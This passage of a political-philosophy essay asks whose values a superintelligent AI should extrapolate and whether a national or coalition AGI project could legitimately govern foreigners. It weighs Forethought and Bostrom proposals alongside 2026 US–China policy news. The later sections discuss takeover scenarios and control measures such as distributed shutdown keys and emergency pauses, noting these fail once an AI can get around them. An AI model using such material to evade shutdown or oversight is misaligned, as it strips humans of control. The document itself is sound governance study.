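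The third step is right that an elected government is not free to do whatever it thinks best. A minister who gave away the country's independence because he thought it would benefit humanity would betray the people who elected him. But the government's mandate limits what it may do as well as whom it must serve. If it can act only on its citizens' behalf, it has no authority over people who never gave it any. This is a reason to build an AI with limited effects rather than one that governs everyone on behalf of one country's citizens.

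The fourth step is the hardest to answer. People who value self-government have good reason to worry about a system in which the rest of the world outnumbers them, even if it treats everyone equally. Yudkowsky prefers to make plans easy to block, which would reduce the danger, and he hopes that humanity's extrapolated wishes would set a few background rules and leave people to run their own lives. But he leaves most such protections out of the starting design, and he calls it "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20%. A small nation could therefore lose its self-government if the AI extrapolated the values of all humanity.

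If citizens can object that being a permanent minority in a base that includes everyone threatens their self-government, outsiders have a stronger objection to a citizens-only base, which gives them no share at all.

Both complaints would be much weaker if each country had its own AI with only domestic effects. Gabriel sees the appeal of aligning an AI with principles of justice that the society using it endorses, because people then live under principles they accept. But he identifies three limits to this approach. A society may widely support oppressive practices. Decent societies that disagree about what is right often come into conflict. And advanced AI may be a global technology that is hard to divide by country, as governments have found with the internet.

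The last reason matters most here. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* argues that an AI's values do not coerce people who can easily use a different AI or do without one. If an assistant refuses to buy meat for someone, she can buy it from a butcher. Someone living under a foreign superintelligence with a decisive advantage would have no such alternative, so its builder would owe her a justification that the maker of a chatbot might not owe.

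### How well decent citizens would treat outsiders

The remaining claim in the national case is that citizens would choose to look after outsiders. Suppose the state that builds the AI has 100 million citizens, and 900 million people live elsewhere. The AI is considering a policy that would raise each citizen's welfare by 10 units and lower each outsider's by 2. Citizens would gain 1 billion units in total, and outsiders would lose 1.8 billion.

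Let w be the weight that citizens, once idealized, give to an outsider's welfare compared with a fellow citizen's. In millions of units, they approve the policy if

1,000 > 1,800w

which is true when w is below about 0.56. If they weight everyone equally (w = 1), they refuse. If they count an outsider's welfare for half as much as a citizen's (w = 0.5), the loss counts as only 900 and they approve. Outsiders' welfare affects the decision in both cases, but citizens set the weight. (CEV looks for agreement and doesn't add up welfare, so this is only a model of how idealized citizens might judge.)

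The same citizens could be very generous in other ways. If a different policy made each citizen lose 1 unit and each outsider gain 1 unit, citizens would lose 100 million units in total and outsiders would gain 900 million. The citizens would approve it at any w above about 0.11. Citizens with a weight of 0.5 would therefore approve both a large aid programme and the harmful policy, so a nation's generosity with aid is not good evidence that it would refuse to profit at other people's expense.

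Including outsiders changes the result even if they are no more impartial than the citizens. Suppose outsiders count a citizen's welfare for half as much as their own. Under the harmful policy, they lose 1,800 million units and count the citizens' gain as 500 million, so they see a net loss of 1,300 million. The citizens see a net gain of only 100 million. The outsiders' objection is much stronger than the citizens' support, so the policy would almost certainly fail.

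Yudkowsky also thinks the hostility between India and Pakistan, or between Israelis and Palestinians, would tend to cancel out if the base included both sides, while goodwill towards everyone would add up. If the base included only one side, that side's hostility would not cancel out in this way. He hopes reflection would weaken hatred too, but a base that includes all of humanity does not have to rely on that alone.

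### What a floor of rights would change

A defender of extrapolating only citizens' values might reply that decent citizens do not decide whether to harm people by weighing interests. A project could build in David Miller's strict duty not to violate foreigners' basic rights, as a limit on what the AI may do to anyone.

The arithmetic shows why that would help. Suppose the loss of 1,800 million units falls entirely on 36 million outsiders, who lose 50 each. The total is the same, so citizens with a weight of 0.5 would still approve. Now suppose every outsider starts with 60 units and needs 20 for a minimally decent life. If the loss is spread evenly, each keeps 58 and the floor allows the policy. If it falls on the 36 million, they keep only 10 each and the floor forbids the policy, whatever the value of w.

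The floor can also change a policy without blocking it. Suppose 90 million outsiders start with only 21 units. An evenly spread loss would leave them with 19, so citizens would have to give each of them 1 unit back. That reduces the citizens' gain to 910 million units and the outsiders' loss to 1,710 million, which counts as 855 million at a weight of 0.5, so the citizens would still approve. The poorest outsiders would end up at the floor, but the other 810 million would each lose 2 units without any say. Miller would probably object to this as well, because he thinks nations must also treat each other fairly.

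Someone has to decide what minimum protection foreigners should get. Gabriel thinks human rights are a promising basis because people from many traditions support them for different reasons. But he says that rights against being harmed, which have wide support, leave many choices open, while rights to food, health care and education give more guidance but have less support. He also draws on the philosopher Henry Shue's view of human rights as protection against the standard threats people face. AI may create new threats, so a list of rights written today could leave out the protection that foreigners most need.

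Yudkowsky refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting design. He says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that imposing them on a majority that disagreed would itself be a way of taking over the world. His refusal is easier to accept if the AI extrapolates the values of all humanity, since the people whose rights are at stake then have some influence on the result. If it extrapolated only citizens' values, outsiders' rights would depend entirely on other people's wishes, so the design would have more need of minimum rights fixed in advance.

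If citizens could later repeal the floor, it would protect foreigners only for as long as citizens wanted it to. Making it irrevocable would permanently limit the state's self-government for the sake of foreigners. Liberal nationalists should be willing to accept that limit, since it only enforces a duty they already recognize. But the limit would have to be in place before the AI started running, and foreigners have good reason to want a part in writing it.

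### Whether reflection would end national partiality

In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a patriot's reaction to basing coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) on all of humanity: "What? You want to include the evil Chinese in your CEV??" He thinks a true CEV that started with only Americans would presumably come to include Chinese values, because people would become more enlightened.

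In an online discussion of this remark, one person said that a well-built CEV of only Americans, or only Chinese people, would be much better than a badly built one. He thought a CEV based on himself, a few friends and some people he trusted would be better still. Another person answered that everyone would prefer a CEV based on their own friends, and that the reason to include more people is compromise. The first person replied that a small, secret project doesn't need to compromise.

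The argument for extrapolating only citizens' values because people trust their compatriots more than foreigners has a weakness. Most people trust their friends more than their compatriots, so the same reasoning would lead a president to extrapolate only the values of his own circle. A nationalist therefore needs a reason to stop at the nation. Duties between compatriots provide one, but only if they still seem justified after reflection.

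Some national partiality probably would not survive extrapolation, because it comes from false beliefs about foreigners or from hatreds that people would be glad to lose, like Fred's hatred of Steve. But if Miller and Scheffler are right, people who understood their relationships perfectly would still see them as a reason to favour some people over others, just as a well-informed mother still favours her son. Compatriots might even become more attached to their nation if the extrapolation imagined them developing their views only in contact with one another.

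This is a problem for the national case, which relies on duties to compatriots to explain why foreigners are left out, and on citizens' decency to reassure those foreigners. If citizens would give up their partiality on reflection, extrapolating only their values will produce much the same result as extrapolating everyone's, and leaving foreigners out achieves little. If they would keep it, foreigners have reason to worry. The best reply is that citizens would keep a moderate partiality that respects other people's rights. That is possible, but it assumes that on reflection they would agree with Miller rather than MacIntyre, whose patriot treats the nation's survival as beyond criticism.

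Nobody can check in advance what citizens would want on reflection, so the choice of whose values to extrapolate has to allow for error. Citizens can reasonably reply that they don't know what the rest of humanity would want either, but foreigners face the greater risk. If everyone's values were extrapolated and citizens were wrong to trust humanity, their own values would still count and could help them resist the rest. If only citizens' values were extrapolated and foreigners were wrong to trust them, foreigners would be protected only by a minimum set of rights, if one had been built in.

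Tomasik's optimism also applies only to a true CEV. A government in a hurry would more likely use something cruder, such as an opinion poll or its own guess about what the public would think. Partiality that comes from ignorance or propaganda would then survive too, which would weaken the case for a citizens-only base.

### Hypothetical wishes and actual self-government

Even if the arguments for excluding foreigners' values succeeded, it is doubtful that a CEV would give citizens self-government. The system would act on what they would decide under conditions that never occur, and once it was running they would not need to vote, argue or even know what it was doing. Even if they were satisfied with the AI's decisions, they would be, in Stilz's terms, takers and not makers of them.

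Gabriel distinguishes principles that someone can justify from principles that people have actively endorsed. He thinks voting can make principles binding in a way that a good argument for them cannot. An idealized wish is closer to a good argument than to a vote. It might show which policy a citizen has most reason to want, but she has not agreed to that policy.

Yudkowsky mostly accepts this. He says that a CEV would have no moral authority and that he would have no obligation to change his mind if it disagreed with him. He thinks people need to make their own decisions so that they can grow up and vote. He describes CEV as emergency first aid for humanity and expects direct voting to replace it as people's actual decisions come closer to their considered wishes. On this view, CEV prepares people for self-government but is not a form of self-government. *SIAI CV critique*, an early response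 to his proposal, favors continuing interaction between a superintelligence and humanity over first working out a "final" collective volition. That would suit an argument from self-determination better, because people could object and be heard.

A state could hold a referendum before switching the AI on. An actual vote would give the project much better authority over citizens than their hypothetical wishes could. But they would be approving a procedure without knowing its results, which is like electing a convention to write a constitution and giving up the right to vote on the text. The decision might also be impossible to reverse. Margalit and Raz require an overwhelming and lasting majority before a group becomes independent because independence is hard to reverse, and giving control to a superintelligence would be much harder to undo.

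The state could instead let citizens see the results first and vote on them. Yudkowsky considers a smaller-scale version, a "Last Judge" who would see the outcome and either approve it or stop the process. He worries that this would give people of the past a veto over the future. An American of 1800 who saw the United States of 2000 might have rejected it because of interracial marriage. A public vote would carry the same risk, since idealizing people's wishes is meant to correct mistakes they have not yet recognized. Deferring more to what citizens actually think strengthens a project's claim to self-determination but reduces what it gains from idealization.

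Stilz's kind monarch considers his subjects' interests without giving them any power, and a citizens-only AI would put foreigners in the same position. Extrapolating everyone's values would give them more influence than that, because what a Kenyan would want on reflection would affect the outcome even if nobody else cared about her. But she still would not have taken part in a decision or had the chance to refuse.

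A referendum in the state building the AI could show that its citizens accept the AI's power over themselves, but it would not help the Kenyan, who would have no vote. Her own country would have to agree separately and be free to refuse.

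## When a national AI could govern everyone

A Kenyan has reason to object to a foreign superintelligence only if it could actually rule her. Countries with a technological lead often gain less control over others than they hope. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, yet it could not make the Soviet Union leave Poland.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might turn into a world government, even if nobody planned it. Forethought, a research organization, defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.

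### From an AI's goals to control of the world

The argument, which Forethought presents as work in progress, has four steps:

1. The first project to build AGI has to decide what goals and rules it will follow. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the last word, including when the written rules are unclear or need changing. The board then controls the AGI and the later systems the project builds.
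2. AGI can do AI research, so progress may speed up dramatically. If this "intelligence explosion" is large enough, superintelligence follows quickly.
3. Superintelligence puts the project so far ahead that it has a decisive advantage, unless others act fast.
4. For a time, the project determines what happens to the world. It might give power back, for instance by publishing its models, but only if it chose to.

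Forethought imagines such a project automating more than 99% of the economy, building an army very quickly, disarming other powers without bloodshed and seizing resources in space. Forethought admits this is speculative.

The first step means that a government could write an AI's goals for use at home, as the Danish plan does, and later find that they applied to everyone. Foreigners who had no reason to care about the goals during drafting would then have a strong reason to care, but the drafting would be over.

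### What has to be true

Forethought assumes that people can control what an AGI does. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out that scientists disagree about how hard this is, and quotes Anthropic's view that it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. If nobody manages it, the first project's AI will pursue goals that nobody chose, so the project will not govern the world for its citizens or anyone else.

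Progress also has to be fast, last long enough and happen mostly inside one project. The evidence is strongest for speed. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 2024 study in which AI models could compete with human AI researchers on two-hour tasks, though people did better on longer ones. Models have improved much since then, so AI will probably do a growing share of AI research. But that does not show how long rapid progress would last. A project could run short of chips or electricity, or have to wait for slow experiments.

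It is more doubtful that one project could keep its lead to itself. Chipmaking depends on companies in several countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and Chinese companies already publish capable models that anyone can download. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres in third countries, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC but Face New AI Chip Curbs*. The change may widen the American lead, but the need for it suggests that a lead is hard to protect.

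Forethought thinks a private company that builds AGI is the least likely kind of builder to end up governing the world, because its own government can watch it and take it over. Nobody can do that to a government, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment unless it shared the model. These threats would work less well against a coalition of governments, which could control the whole supply chain and would have fewer rivals outside it. So the coalition that Forethought recommends would be more likely than a single country to gain the power to govern the world.

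Forethought calls an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but says only that nobody can rule out one fast, sustained and concentrated enough to produce a world government. That possibility is reason enough to discuss legitimacy in advance, because a project with a decisive advantage would not need to persuade anyone.

### The case for a coalition of democracies

If the first project might govern the world, Forethought tentatively thinks several democracies should run it together. It claims only that this possibility makes a coalition more attractive than it would otherwise be.

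Its main argument against a project run by one country is that that country could become a dictatorship. In a joint project, partners with real control could resist if one member's government turned authoritarian. They would also insist on checks from the start, because each would fear the others.

Forethought makes three arguments against going further and giving every country a share of control. The first is that the United States would have to give up a lot of power, so pressing for global democracy might lead it to build AGI alone. This is a serious practical worry, but an excluded country can reply that American reluctance does not weaken its claim to a share.

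The second argument uses a survey of 24 countries, in which 64% of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the army. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, only 31% did. Forethought infers that including everyone might make authoritarian rule more likely.

The gap is large, but 31% is still almost a third of the coalition's own public. People who want a strong leader at home may not want one for the world, especially a foreign one. The argument also judges people by their country's average, so it would give a say to a German who wants a strongman but not to a Kenyan who has campaigned against strongmen all her life. If support for democracy is the test, it would be fairer to protect democracy through the project's rules, for example by requiring very large majorities for anything that concentrates power.

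### Does representing more people answer those left out?

The third argument compares how many people would have a say. Moving from one person in charge to a hundred million people with a say is a gain of eight orders of magnitude (eight multiplications by ten), while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. Forethought concludes that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding autocracy. It adds that most beings who matter morally are future people, animals or digital minds, whom neither a national nor a global arrangement would represent.

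The arithmetic is right, but measuring inclusion in orders of magnitude also weakens the case for a coalition. The United States has roughly 340 million people, so a purely American project would cover about 8.5 of the 9.9 orders of magnitude between one person and everyone. The nine countries that Forethought proposes as founders have about 750 million people, which adds only another 0.3. By this measure, the coalition is hardly better than the single state it is meant to improve on. A dictator who gave nine friends a vote would gain one order of magnitude, about as much as the coalition would gain by admitting the other seven billion people.

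Counting people is also a poor way to measure moral diversity. A random sample of a thousand people from the whole world might contain more moral disagreement than the dictator's ten, and perhaps some views that are rare in all nine founding countries.

Even a perfect measure of diversity would not resolve the objection of the people left out, which is that they have no say in who rules them. An excluded person has no more say when 750 million strangers share control than when 340 million do. The coalition more than doubles the number of people who share control, but it still excludes about 91% of humanity, compared with about 96% for an American project.

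The coalition could help her in other ways, since nine governments are less likely than one to agree on treating her brutally, and one of them may share her concerns. But better treatment would not give her a part in the decision. The fact that animals and future people also have no vote doesn't justify excluding her, because she could use a vote and they could not.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) acknowledges that such a restricted group of countries is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to keep one nation from deciding everything.

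### Three ways to organize a project

In that paper, Forethought models the coalition on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organization that built a global satellite network and gave members votes in proportion to their investment. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Other countries could buy in, and countries outside the project that accepted its rules would share a reserved 10% of the equity.

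Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as limits on the AI's goals, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need support from other founders. But the founders together would hold 67% of the votes, just over the threshold, so they could make even major decisions without anyone else's support.

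The votes would be fixed to stop a country from gaining control by increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Forethought concedes that fixed votes could become far out of proportion to countries' populations.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AGI to one or more companies whose shares people and governments worldwide can buy. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Foreigners could at least buy shares in such a company, whereas a nationalized American project, Bostrom argues, would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership and influence, even if American democracy kept control of it.

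He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The coefficient is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and about 0.96 for an American project, even if all Americans have equal influence over it and foreigners have none.

But on the same assumptions, a national project in India, with nearly 18% of the world's people, would score about 0.82 and easily beat open investment. Nobody would conclude from this that India was entitled to rule the world. The measure also assumes that influence follows ownership, whereas Bostrom suggests separating them. In his illustration, some shares carry one vote and others a thousand. If 1% of the shares carried a thousand votes each and the rest carried one, that 1% would hold about 91% of the votes.

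Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and asks what realistic alternative would give them more. That is a fair question for critics who prefer a national project. Open investment may be the least bad option, but that would not by itself show that shareholders are entitled to govern people who own no shares.

| Design | Who controls the AI's goals | Who has a say | What outsiders can rely on |
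|---|---|---|---|
| National project | The host government | At best, its citizens | The host's restraint |
| Forethought's coalition | The United States, with at least five of its eight co-founders | Member states, weighted by investment | Promises and a share of the profits, if they follow the rules |
| Bostrom's open investment | A company's board, under the host's laws | Anyone who can buy voting shares | Dividends, property law and foreign investors' interest in keeping the company independent |

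A project run by the United Nations would represent far more people than any of these. Forethought accepts that it would be more legitimate but considers it less feasible, and worries about concessions to authoritarian states and deadlock in the Security Council. Bostrom doubts that an international organization could move fast enough or keep its secrets.

### The fear that a worse state will get there first

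A national project's supporters may admit that nobody authorized their country to decide for the world and still say it has to act. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some state will probably gain a decisive advantage through AI.
2. If a democracy holds back, that state may be a dictatorship.
3. A dictatorship would treat outsiders much worse than a democracy would.
4. So a democracy may try to get there first, even without outsiders' consent.

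Versions of this idea already influence American policy debates. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a government-run American project would aim to beat rival states, and she agrees that it is essential to stop autocracies from using AI to dominate the world. But she thinks the project should be ready to give up racing if it cannot build AGI safely.

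One reason is that states misjudge their rivals' progress. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later believed mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them reckless. They accepted a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. She also thinks Western observers have often overestimated Chinese AI. If the first two premises are false, a government that acts on them can make them true, because its rival will see a race and join it.

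She also advises any such project to prepare for a nuclear-armed rival to threaten strikes once it believes the project is close to success. Rivals might sabotage or steal the model first. To avoid this, the project's leaders would need a way to use their advantage that is non-violent, leaves adversaries their sovereignty and provokes no retaliation. She says this may be impossible, in which case the project should put diplomacy ahead of winning.

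A defender can reply that diplomacy fails against a government that cheats. Some rivals may cheat, which is a reason to develop ways of checking compliance. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests devices built into AI chips to block forbidden training, and thinks research teams could have good prototypes after about 18 months of concerted work.

Even if all the premises are true, the argument supports much less than a superintelligence that serves only one country's citizens. Someone who wrestles a gun from an attacker protects the bystanders, but she may not then use it to order them around. If the danger is that a dictatorship will dominate everyone, a democracy may be justified in preventing that, but it does not need to govern Kenya to do so, and it certainly does not need to leave Kenyans' wishes out of its AI. A project that considered their wishes would be easier to defend as protection.

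China's leaders can make the same argument about the United States. They may be wrong about which country would treat outsiders worse, but if each side believes the argument about the other, they will end up in the race that both say they fear.

### What Washington and Beijing have said and done

An executive order of September 29, 2026 directs US federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and for now the two terms mean the same thing, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). So when Donald Trump calls the United States the world leader in superintelligence, he is talking about AI in general.

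In a speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and said the United States would not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). At home, his government has relied on voluntary commitments from six technology companies about controls and audits. It has also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. When the Justice Department announced its own task force in November, Attorney General Todd Blanche said it would help ensure that these technologies "serve the American people", as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports. That is a natural aim for an attorney general, but it doesn't address the interests of people in other countries.

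On November 15 the United States signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains with nine partners, including Japan, India, Singapore and Qatar, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Unlike Forethought's coalition, this is a security agreement rather than a joint project to build AGI, and not all its members are democracies. The next day Washington announced the new chip rule, which requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to several countries, including Singapore, but exempts American-based companies. Singapore's partnership with the United States evidently did not give it control over a decision that affected it.

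At the same summit, Xi Jinping called for wider use of AI and closer regional cooperation on data and digital infrastructure. He offered $20 million for cooperation among the summit's members, according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He sounded more cooperative than Trump but was no more specific about giving other countries a say in the goals of Chinese systems. Beijing said it was strongly dissatisfied with the chip rule and threatened countermeasures.

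The two governments have begun to discuss risks. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Before the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But he warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

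After the summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the account of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI "under human control".

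An agreement on human control could prevent a terrible accident, but it would not help a Kenyan much, because the humans in control would be American or Chinese officials. Neither government has announced a plan to base a superintelligence on its citizens' idealized wishes or said publicly what it would owe other countries if it gained a decisive advantage.

### What remains of the case for a bounded membership

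Suppose one state gains that advantage and uses it to set rules for everyone. The theories that justify counting only compatriots were developed in a world of many states and were not written about this case, so the steps below are inferences from their principles.

For Blake and Nagel, duties to limit inequality come from living under the same coercive law. If an American AI enforced rules in Kenya, Kenyans would be under its coercion too, and how much the builders owed them would depend on what it enforced. If it only stopped other countries from building certain weapons, Kenyans could demand a justification for that ban, but Kenya would still run its own taxes and property law. If it managed the world economy, a Kenyan would have the same complaint about inequality as someone in Ohio. The builders probably could not escape these duties by saying that the AI acted only in Americans' name,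 since colonial governments did not escape them on Nagel's account.

Goodin's idea that states divide up the work of protecting everyone supports a similar conclusion for a different reason. A lifeguard who sends all the other lifeguards home has to watch the whole beach. Likewise, a project that left other governments unable to protect their people would take on responsibility for those people. It could not justify giving its own citizens first claim by saying that other governments, such as Kenya's, look after their own.

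Miller argues that democracies need the trust a shared nationality creates. But a superintelligence might collect taxes and keep order whether or not people trusted each other. If it could, his argument would be a much weaker reason for giving each nation its own institutions, including the nation that built the AI. Even if trust still mattered, Americans' trust in one another would give Kenyans no reason to trust Americans.

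Margalit and Raz argue that groups should decide on their own independence partly because no impartial tribunal could enforce its rulings. A superintelligence might be such a tribunal, so it could undermine part of the case for national self-government. But one that extrapolated only American wishes would not be impartial between Americans and other groups.

Nearly every country would have a complaint against a foreign AI under Stilz's test of whether people can affirm the institutions that rule them. Even if people later voted to accept the AI, as Hawaiians eventually voted for statehood, the vote would be very weak evidence that they affirmed it, because a superintelligence could have shaped their opinions.

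Arguments for a country's right to control its membership do not help the builders either. Walzer allows a country to keep foreigners out, but he calls it tyranny to govern people permanently while denying them citizenship. By that standard, a state whose AI governed Kenya would have to offer Kenyans citizenship or stop governing them. Wellman defends a right not to associate, but Kenyans have that right too, and a worldwide AI would force an association on them. Blake lets citizens refuse duties that newcomers would impose on them, but here the citizens' own project would have created the duties by governing people abroad.

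Partiality for its own sake is the argument this scenario weakens least. Americans might still have good reasons to care more about one another, just as parents do about their children, but it is hard to work out which resources they could use to act on them. A nation may favour its members with its own resources, but if a project controlled 99% of the world's economy, it would be harder to tell its resources from everyone else's. Land in orbit or minerals on the Moon would not become American because an American AI reached them first. If favouring compatriots required keeping power over others, the national relationship would also start to rest on injustice, which would count against it under Miller's own test.

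### Conditions for a legitimate national project

A state might avoid most of these problems by building an AI that cannot rule anyone abroad. No published source gives a complete test for this, but the arguments so far suggest some conditions.

A national AI should have power only over the people who authorized it. A system that runs Danish hospitals needs a Danish mandate. If a system could do far more, the limit has to cover what it is permitted to do as well as what its builders intend, since intentions can change after an election. There may be a narrow exception for stopping another state from dominating the world. The national project would have to accept the same restriction itself, because a state that enforces a ban on domination while exempting itself is dominating the others.

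Other countries also need guarantees of their sovereignty. Forethought's draft treaty includes a promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, but lists it among the benefits for countries "in good standing", meaning those that have stopped training advanced models without permission and have not attacked members. Countries that refuse to meet these conditions would lose both the promise and AI-related trade. If all peoples have a right to self-determination, the guarantee should be unconditional, not a reward for joining somebody else's scheme. There may be good reasons to limit dangerous training and punish states that ignore the limit, but penalties for dangerous conduct should be proportionate and leave the guarantee in place.

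A state with a decisive advantage could not reassure anyone with a promise alone. Bostrom suggests giving cryptographic keys to several countries, each of which would regularly send a signed message to the data centres. If too few messages arrived, the machines would stop. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, for example, any six countries could shut the system down by withholding theirs. Forethought has a similar plan, but gives this power only to the founding members. Countries outside the project would need some of the keys to be protected, although this would increase the risk that a hostile coalition stopped the project for bad reasons. The arrangement would also work only while the AI could not get around it, so other countries would need the keys well before it became superintelligent.

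People need to be able to correct the AI's goals, pause it or withdraw powers they gave it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a board should approve irreversible steps only by a supermajority, and that both technical staff and leaders should be able to trigger an emergency pause. But a project that can reverse anything can also reverse its guarantees to foreigners. It should therefore make those guarantees hard to revoke while keeping the AI's powers easy to withdraw.

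The project's authority should be temporary until there is an agreement that outsiders have helped to make. Forethought proposes replacing the coalition's first arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. It expects people to design better institutions once they have had time to think, with help from advanced AI. That seems sensible, but the founders would enter the later negotiations already in control. If the old arrangement continued after failed talks, they would have little reason to compromise. An expiry date would help outsiders more if the AI lost its powers abroad on that day unless outsiders agreed to renew them.
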